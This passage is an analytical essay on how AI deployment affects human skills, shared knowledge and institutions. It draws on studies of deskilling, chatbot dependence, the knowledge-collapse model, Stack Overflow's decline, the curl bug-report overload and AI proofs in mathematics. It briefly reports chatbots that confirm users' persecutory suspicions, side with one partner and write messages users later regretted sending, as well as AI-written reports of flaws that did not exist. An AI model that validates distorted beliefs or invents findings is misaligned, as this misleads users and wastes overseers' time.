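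Measuring how AI use changes people's unaided skill requires a test without AI, and that change is a possible estimand in its own right. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a test with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. During maths practice, some pupils used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. Compared with pupils without AI, practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hinting version. But in a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hinting version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

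*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar result among software engineers. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers worked on two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew, and half of them had an AI assistant. They then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. On average, the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

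Making mistakes probably helped the engineers without AI to learn. The Decoder reports that they ran into many more errors specific to Trio, which would have forced them to learn how it works. How engineers used the assistant seemed to matter too. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked it conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been keener to learn.

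AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people online a series of 15 fraction problems. About half could ask for help with the first 12 from GPT-5, which the researchers had given the answers, and then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 57% right and skipped 20%, while the other group got 74% right and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

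The method probably exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude people who could not do fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. They then ran a second experiment with 667 people and tested everyone's ability beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with 71% correct in the AI group and 77% in the other. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

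In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. This fits the results from the Turkish pupils, though again people chose how to use the AI. Both experiments lasted only about 15 minutes and paid people the same regardless of how well they did. Some participants may just have been annoyed to lose the assistant, so the results are weak evidence about persistence over months.

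AI tutoring can also work very well. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, tested an AI tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. In one week, half of the students worked at home with the tutor while the others attended a class built around solving problems together, and the groups swapped the following week. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, judging by median scores on tests before and after the lessons, and they typically spent less time. The tutor took them through each problem step by step, using solutions that the teachers had written. The researchers tested students straight after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

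A teacher who wants pupils to learn would therefore do better with an AI tutor that withholds answers than with an ordinary chatbot. But pupils can usually open an ordinary chatbot as well. A school assessing the whole deployment would have to measure what pupils learn when both are available, because they will have both at home.

### Relying on AI for company and decisions

People also ask AI for company and personal advice, where there may be no correct answer to test them on. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and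 less sociable with other people.

The link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that chatbots make people lonely, because participants decided how much to use them beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of having one. It did randomly assign the kind of conversation, which gave better evidence about that, and the results were mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose freely, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

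In January 2026, Anthropic researchers and their colleagues published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for harmful reliance in about 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. An AI model rated each conversation for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that it would lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that other people were persecuting them, call a partner manipulative after hearing one side of the story, or write an entire message for the user to send to that partner.

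Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have roughly 770 severe cases of distorted beliefs every day. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why.

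The ratings measure the potential for harm, not what happened to people afterwards. But in some conversations, users said they had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it because the words did not sound like their own. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher, on average, than other conversations. A company that judged its chatbot by user approval could therefore make this problem worse while its scores improved.

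Most of the conversations in the study were not disempowering, but a person can still come to rely too heavily on AI through conversations that are all harmless. Suppose a new manager asks a chatbot about every difficult decision. It is right 80% of the time and she would be right 70% of the time, so asking makes sense at first. But if deciding for herself would have steadily raised her success rate to 85% over a year, asking leads to better decisions only for the first eight months. If she keeps asking after that, she will make worse decisions than she could have made alone, and her colleagues will have missed whatever they might have learned from discussing those decisions with her.

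Every reply in this example could be the best answer available. An evaluator who compared the chatbot with the manager would also find that it did better than her every time, because she never got the practice that would have improved her judgement. The evaluator would see the harm only by comparing her year with the one she would have had without the chatbot. Using a chatbot for company can have the same kind of effect. Spending one evening with a chatbot instead of a friend does very little harm, but a friendship may not survive a hundred such evenings, even if every conversation was kind and sensible.

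Someone who has no friends to call could gain from spending the same hundred evenings with a companion chatbot. Assessors therefore have to find out what the chatbot replaces for different users, and follow those users long enough to see whether their other relationships change.

### Skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without regret. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Calculators are another encouraging example. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical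 skills. But they also point out that a calculator leaves the reasoning to the pupil, which a chatbot may not do.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a response to the Polish study, that some of what looks like deskilling is *skill reallocation*. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for growths can spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent, working badly or misleading.

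Losing a skill does little harm if the AI system is nearly always available, or if the work can wait until the system is back. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy when its software fails, but an intensive-care unit has to treat emergencies immediately, so its staff need to remain competent without AI even if they rarely work that way.

Losing a skill matters more if people need it to supervise the system. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which automation left pilots' manual control largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a different study in which pilots' manual skills did decline. Either loss matters in an aircraft, because pilots may have to take over from the autopilot when something has already gone wrong. A driver who forgets how to read a map is in much less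 danger, since a wrong turn is usually obvious and easy to correct.

Human supervision also has drawbacks. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently made poor use of it. If the same were true with real patients, a hospital that kept its doctors in charge would have to show that they prevented enough serious errors to justify the diagnoses they got wrong.

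Lost skills also have to be recoverable. If some doctors still practise without the software, they can teach others when a supplier raises its price or withdraws the product. If none do, the hospital depends on the supplier, however accurate the software is. Skills that other skills build on need more protection, because a student who never learns to write simple programs may be unable to judge complicated ones.

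Hospitals can check whether these conditions hold. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the software switched off. Practising on real patients would lower average detection slightly. With the assumed detection rates of 36.5% with AI and 22.4% without it, doing 5% of colonoscopies unaided would lower the average by 0.7 percentage points. Practising on simulations or recorded examinations would avoid this loss.

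These safeguards are much harder to apply to personal decisions. A hospital can test its doctors and keep a few specialists in reserve, but nobody audits how well people decide whether to leave a job or forgive a friend. Someone who has handed those decisions to a chatbot may not notice that their own judgement has weakened, and no colleague can decide for them.

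## How more accurate AI can reduce shared knowledge

When a programmer tracks down an obscure bug and posts the fix online, many other people can use it. If an AI system finds the bug for her, she gets back to work sooner and usually posts nothing. Her skill may suffer, and everyone who would have read the post may be worse off too. This loss to others is a spillover, and it can happen even when the AI's advice is better than anything she would have found herself.

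In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this loss mathematically and conclude that AI advice can become so accurate that people end up worse off. The paper is pure theory, so its value depends on whether its assumptions hold.

### Learning that helps other people

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge*, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. *Context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, because a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

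Effort produces both context-specific and general knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and a little about the disease, which she passes on to other doctors. But her reward comes from helping the patient, so she ignores the benefit to other doctors when she decides how hard to work. In the basic model, AI supplies only context-specific knowledge. As its advice improves, she gains less from working the case out herself, so she makes less effort and less general knowledge reaches the next generation.

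Let X measure how precisely a generation understands the general facts. The generation adds kE to this stock, where E is its total effort and k is the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields. Then the world changes by an amount D, for example because new diseases appear, and some of the knowledge goes out of date. The next generation inherits

X′ = 1 / [1/(X + kE) + D]

If nobody makes any effort, E is zero and X shrinks towards zero. Effort also depends on X, since people benefit less from studying a case when they lack the general knowledge to make sense of it. When knowledge falls, people therefore make less effort, which lowers knowledge further.

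### When knowledge runs out

Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is 6, the chosen effort is proportional to X³, so when knowledge halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter but the effort people make falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. If ε is 2, people still make half the effort when only a quarter is needed, so knowledge recovers.

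When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on the AI's accuracy. Up to a certain threshold, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough and loses it all otherwise. More accurate AI raises the amount it needs to start with. Above the threshold, every society eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. The change can be abrupt, because the stock that a society can sustain may still be large just below the threshold.

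This trap cannot occur when the elasticity is below 4, but more accurate AI still lowers the long-run stock of knowledge. Under a mild technical condition, as accuracy increases, welfare rises to a peak and then falls. Improving advice that is already good adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it remains.

### A simplified example

A much simpler version shows how welfare can fall as accuracy rises. It is not the original model, but has the same form as a summary by Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the paper. Let a be the AI's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and suppose that general knowledge G settles at 1 − a. Welfare is the value of the advice minus the cost of the lost knowledge:

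W = √a − 0.8(1 − G) = √a − 0.8a

| AI accuracy | Value of advice | Cost of lost knowledge | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Welfare peaks where its slope, 1/(2√a) − 0.8, is zero. That gives √a = 0.625, or an accuracy a of about 0.39. A perfectly accurate AI (a = 1) leaves people no better off than one with an accuracy of about 0.06.

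A per-use comparison would not show the reversal. An evaluator who tested only the advice would see its value rise from 0.62 to 1 as accuracy rises from 0.39 to 1. Each user would also be right to prefer the more accurate system, because one person's choice has almost no effect on G.

The result depends heavily on the weight of 0.8, which is arbitrary. With a weight of 0.5 or less, welfare would keep rising as the AI became more accurate, up to perfect accuracy. With a weight above 1, a perfectly accurate AI would be worse than none.

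Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add noise to AI advice. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first suppress the advice entirely, then allow it up to the best level of accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a limit on accuracy would be hard to define or enforce across borders. The limit would also have to be set precisely, because when a very large community shares its knowledge and the elasticity is above 4, the best accuracy is more than four-fifths of the level at which collapse becomes certain.

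Better sharing of human knowledge always raises welfare in the model, and Kallel and El Louadi prefer that remedy. How a system pools the knowledge also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In that model, systems trained on local or topic-specific beliefs improved learning, and replacing them with a single global system made people worse informed about at least one question.

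### How much effort people would withdraw

Collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. If it is above 4, a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 34%, which is a drastic response. Kallel and El Louadi expect this elasticity to vary between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, but effort could fall sharply in unmonitored work that people do only for the result. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise say that compulsory training makes effort in medicine less elastic.

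Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the response by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. They would count contributions to shared documents and public explanations as well as completed tasks. The study would capture only visible contributions over a fairly short period. It also wouldn't directly test the threshold of 4, because they define elasticity as the response to AI accuracy, while the original paper defines it as the response to the reward for effort.

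In the model, everyone learns for private gain and general knowledge is a by-product. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that some people produce and preserve general knowledge as their main activity. Robbins gives an example from anthropology of grandmothers past childbearing age who use decades of experience to help younger relatives survive. Senior doctors and engineers could do the same for their professions, and AI advice would not remove their reason to do so.

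The objection is a good one, because even a small, steady supply of general knowledge from such people would stop the stock from reaching zero. But more accurate AI would still lower the stock, because everyone else would cut back. The objection also assumes that societies keep training and paying specialists whose juniors rely on AI.

### Knowledge that AI adds

The basic model's weakest assumption is that AI contributes no general knowledge. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues add a fixed flow of general knowledge from *synthetic data*, which AI systems generate without human effort. The stock of general knowledge can then never reach zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But the flow does not depend on the advice's accuracy, even though the same technical progress may improve both. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy and find that general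 knowledge can then increase.

AI now adds to general knowledge in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version written for a computer proof checker. The result implies two other central conjectures, so others can build on it if enough mathematicians understand it.

Mathematics is also the easiest case. Acemoglu and colleagues had named formal proof checking as an area where AI could create real novelty, because a computer can confirm each result. They think their basic assumption fits fields where checking is slow or expensive. An AI system can propose a better way to treat back pain or teach reading, but someone still has to test it on patients or pupils to find out whether it works. The 2026 proofs refute the assumption for mathematics but leave it open for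 medicine and teaching. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the assumption also fails in parts of natural science, citing AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now a shared resource for biologists.

AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a publishable report. In another extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI improve the pooling of knowledge and find that general knowledge still declines as accuracy rises, as long as pooling does not improve too quickly.

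AI could instead damage the knowledge it learns from. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, modelled pairs of people who share the benefits of joint work. AI reduces the effort the work takes, but gets worse as more people use it, because it trains on its own output. In the model, AI always lowers average welfare if people had good reason to do the work before it arrived and it deteriorates fast enough that some of them keep working without it. In one of the paper's examples, half the population adopts AI and average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25. People who switch to AI lose about as much from the lower quality as they gain from the saved effort, and their partners bear the same loss without that gain.

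That result assumes that wider use makes AI worse. So far AI has improved greatly while its use has spread, so any such damage has not outweighed developers' improvements.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best evidence that AI replaces public effort comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023 with those on four similar sites. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, should have affected the other sites less, because two were for programmers in Russia and China, where it was officially unavailable, and two were for advanced mathematics, which it was then bad at.

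Six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer posts than expected from the comparison. The average fall over the six months was 15%. Both figures include questions and answers. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, but that estimate was less certain.

The missing posts included good ones as well as bad ones. Readers' votes on new posts hardly changed, and users with 11 to 100 earlier posts cut back about as much as those with one to ten. Posts by first-time users fell only slightly. The more experienced users mainly cut back on answers, which contain most of the knowledge.

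The decline has gone much further since. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 17,938 questions in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026. The last figure is 99.3% below the March 2014 peak. AI can't be responsible for all of that decline, because questions peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*.

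AI's share of the decline has become harder to isolate because AI has also reached the other sites, so the original comparison no longer works. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, instead projected earlier trends for questions about 30 programming languages. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions was about 80% below the projection. This method attributes the whole gap to AI, including any part that had other causes.

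Easy questions disappeared fastest. Han and colleagues used an AI model, checked against human ratings, to grade 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions probably fell too, because the total shrank so much. For every 100 questions the old trend predicted, about 20 remained, and 54% of 20 is about 11, compared with 15 before.

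If people put the effort AI saves them into new learning, that learning could replace the knowledge they no longer produce. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that found a little of this on Stack Overflow. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by about 1,700. But one novel question may be worth more than six routine ones, and programmers may be using their freed time to learn things that never appear on Stack Overflow.

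### Lost or merely private

Programmers may also be explaining just as much to one another where researchers cannot see, such as in company chats. Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, studied the activity of about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between 2019 and 2025. Before AI tools spread, programmers tended to review and discuss other people's work more in quarters when they produced more code than usual. After mid-2022, that link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 surveyed programmers, it weakened around the time each said they had started using AI.

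The timing makes AI a likely cause, but a weaker link does not necessarily mean less discussion. Programmers may have produced more code while talking as much as before. Jiang also could not see private code, email or chat services.

A move to private channels would still be a loss to the public, though a smaller one. Only a company's staff can learn from its internal chat. Conversations with a chatbot may improve later versions of it, so some of the knowledge could reach other people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the AI company would own what used to be a public resource, and competitors could not train on it.

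The evidence supports the first step of the model, in which AI replaces effort that used to help other people. The data from Stack Overflow and GitHub do not measure how much programmers know or how good their software is, so they do not show that the stock of general knowledge has fallen or that anyone now makes worse decisions. Old answers remain online and existing knowledge goes out of date gradually, so either effect could take years to appear.

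### AI and the range of science

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* uses the same phrase for a different danger, that knowledge will narrow rather than run out. Language models tend to produce ideas near the centre of what people have already written, so relying on them heavily could crowd out unusual ideas unless people see enough value in looking elsewhere.

Hao, Xu and colleagues found some narrowing in scientific papers that used AI (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Nature, January 2026). They searched 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI with the help of a language model. Most of that period came before chatbots, so the results mainly concern older kinds of machine learning.

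Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used each paper's title and abstract to place it in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that they built less on each other's work.

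According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but the study cannot show this. It compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science before and after AI. If AI papers are added to the others, the range of science as a whole cannot shrink, however tightly the AI papers cluster. It would shrink only if scientists gave up projects on more unusual topics to write AI papers, and the study does not measure what they would have worked on otherwise.

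It is also uncertain whether AI causes the differences between individual scientists who use it and those who don't. Scientists who take up AI may already be more ambitious or better funded. Hao and colleagues still found the differences when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

Even so, the incentive they describe resembles the one in the knowledge-collapse model. AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, and a scientist who writes one can expect more citations, even if the field would learn more from work on a neglected question. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, people now largely ask AI about well-documented topics, and the questions they still post are more often about obscure ones. AI can therefore draw human effort towards data-rich subjects or away from them, depending on whether people use it to produce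 new results or to look up answers.

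## How institutions change when AI output becomes cheap

Employers, software projects and public offices rely on good work taking effort. AI removes much of that effort, which can damage an institution in three ways even when the AI's work is good. A polished application stops showing that the applicant is able or keen, because anyone can produce one. Reports can arrive faster than people can check them. And officials who make the final decision may stop judging for themselves, because the software is usually right.

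Most of this harm belongs in S, the part of total harm not tied to any single use, because removing one application or one report would change almost nothing. An institution may also adapt, or end up working better than before, though the benefits often go to people other than those harmed.

### What a job application used to show

A good programmer can read a job advert and quickly explain how she would do the work, while a weak one would need much longer and usually won't bother. An employer can therefore learn something about an applicant's ability from a well-tailored application, even if the job involves no writing. Economists call this kind of effort a *signal*, following Michael Spence's work in 1973.

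In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for one-off jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. An AI model graded the written proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

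Before ChatGPT's release, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Better-tailored proposals usually took more time to write, and workers who spent more time on their proposals were more likely to finish the job. After AI tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish. Among proposals written with the hiring site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

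To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, workers had to compete mainly on price, and able workers tended to ask for more. Employers could learn little from workers' ratings and other visible details, which explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

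Able workers bore most of the losses in the simulation. Average pay fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off, even counting the time they saved on writing. Employers came out slightly ahead, because lower pay more than made up for weaker workers.

The 19% and 14% are simulation results, not observations of the real market. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability from workers' bids and the time they spent applying, without measuring the quality of their code. The simulation gave employers nothing to replace the proposals, whereas a real employer could set a short paid test. In the actual data, the share of jobs that led to a hire was only 3% lower after ChatGPT's release, and the completion rate was 1% lower. The market therefore kept working, but those figures don't measure whether employers still hired the best people.

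Some workers probably gained. A good programmer who writes poor English, whom employers may have passed over before, can now send a clear proposal. But the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, so employers had more to read and less reason to trust any of them.

### Accurate reports that overloaded curl

Software maintainers have faced a similar flood. curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, with about thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and printers. In 2019 the project began a *bug bounty*, which pays people who report security flaws. According to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and paid just over $100,000 in rewards.

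In the early years of curl's bug bounty, more than 15% of reports described a real security flaw. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried using a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

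That overload came from bad reports, so a per-use comparison would have caught it, but the next one came from good reports. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that from March, invented flaws had almost disappeared and the share of real ones was back to 15% or 16%. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, fewer than five described real flaws. In the same amount of time it was now receiving about 200, and about 30 of them described real flaws. The number of real flaws to deal with had risen at least sixfold, even though reports had become much more accurate.

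A real flaw also takes more work than an invented one. Maintainers have to confirm it, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when it entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says this takes hours to days per report. His slides include an estimate by the company Contrast Security for one large business program. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and spending half an hour reviewing each one would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

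The maintainers felt they could not ignore the reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the reports are "typically accurate and correct", so ignoring them would leave users exposed. By May he was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, he put the rate at about ten new reports a day. The project limited each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, because AI-assisted proposals were multiplying too.

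curl then changed how it handles security. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that reports of low or medium severity now go on a public page, where outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can read the page too, and have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it. The overload has therefore passed some risk on to curl's users, even though the reports that caused it were mostly right.

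The measured accuracy of such reports depends on what counts as an error. In November an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent the project 45 reports of suspected security flaws in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were security flaws and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it warned about. The service's accuracy was 91% if any real bug counts and 11% if only security flaws do. No user had ever run into most of the bugs. Thirteen days later, eleven still had no fix.

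Users have nonetheless gained a safer program. Stenberg brought the October release forward by a few weeks to fix one significant flaw, and it fixed 21 others as well. Those flaws existed before AI found them, and attackers can use the same tools. A commenter on *High-Quality Chaos* who works on HAProxy, another free program, said some of the bugs reported in HAProxy were more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports once that backlog was gone. Stenberg also thinks the wave will probably slow eventually. If it does, a temporary overload will have led to a lasting improvement. The maintainers will have borne most of that overload, while many companies that build curl into their products pay nothing towards its upkeep.

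### The rush to patch

Once maintainers publish a fix, every organisation that uses the software has to install it, which can break something else. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites around the world. An alert in October led to urgent calls for organisations to update.

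On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went down. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" in its statement, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the trouble lasted three days.

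The NSA's outage came at the end of a week of technology failures. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and Apple had failures on 16 and 17 November. Investigators found no common cause, though many people had suspected a connection. In *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026), Clayton calls the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes".

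Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that officials at that hearing attributed the failures to emerging AI capabilities, ageing infrastructure and more frequent patching and upgrades. The FBI had seen no sign of malicious activity. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that AI agents had not caused the outage. Officials have specifically linked only the NSA's failure to flaws that AI helped to find, and that failure involved no error by the AI itself.

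More patching can cause more outages even if each patch is as reliable as before. Suppose one patch in 500 takes down an important system. An organisation that installs 10 patches a month can expect an outage about every four years. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the organisation installs 100 patches a month, it can expect an outage every five months.

Waiting to install a patch is dangerous too. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report on attackers who use language models to work out from a patch which flaw it repairs, and then exploit that flaw. An organisation that patches quickly accepts more outages in return for fewer break-ins. Because the news covers outages but not prevented break-ins, patching quickly will tend to look worse than it is. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said the government would ask companies to share more information about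 big patches before they take effect. That would be an easy change, and it could help people such as a bank's customers, who suffer when a patch fails but don't choose when it is installed.

### Mathematics without errors

Mathematics is the clearest test case for how a per-use comparison differs from a whole-deployment assessment, because AI can now produce proofs with almost no errors. A mistake is extremely unlikely once a computer has checked a proof and someone has confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. With r close to zero, V × r stays close to zero however many proofs AI produces. If AI proofs still harm mathematics, nearly all the harm must be in S.

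In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The objection to AI-generated proofs resembles the one about job applications. A mathematician who solved a famous problem nearly always had to understand something new and could then teach it to others, so universities could treat the solution as good evidence that the person deserved a job. An AI-generated proof can solve the problem without anyone learning why the answer is true, and a young mathematician who spent three years on the same problem may have no result to show for the work.

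*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

The survey measured expectations, so it can't show how many people will leave. People who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the answers may be out of date. Following these people for several years and comparing their careers with those of earlier graduates would provide better evidence. Even so, 70% is high enough for universities to take the worry seriously now.

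There is also a good case that mathematics gains, because AI can check old work as well as add results that others can build on. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents did work that few human referees could have done, completing the proof and finding errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

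People can also come to understand a proof after an AI has produced it. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened an AI proof about the speed of certain algorithms in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). In November, Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through and understood an AI proof of a quantum computing conjecture that bears his name.

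These examples are encouraging, but they involve famous results, which attract expert readers. Hundreds of lesser results released on one day may not, and then mathematicians, like curl's maintainers, would have more correct work than they have time to absorb. Computer checking removes the need to look for mistakes, but someone still has to decide which results matter and explain them.

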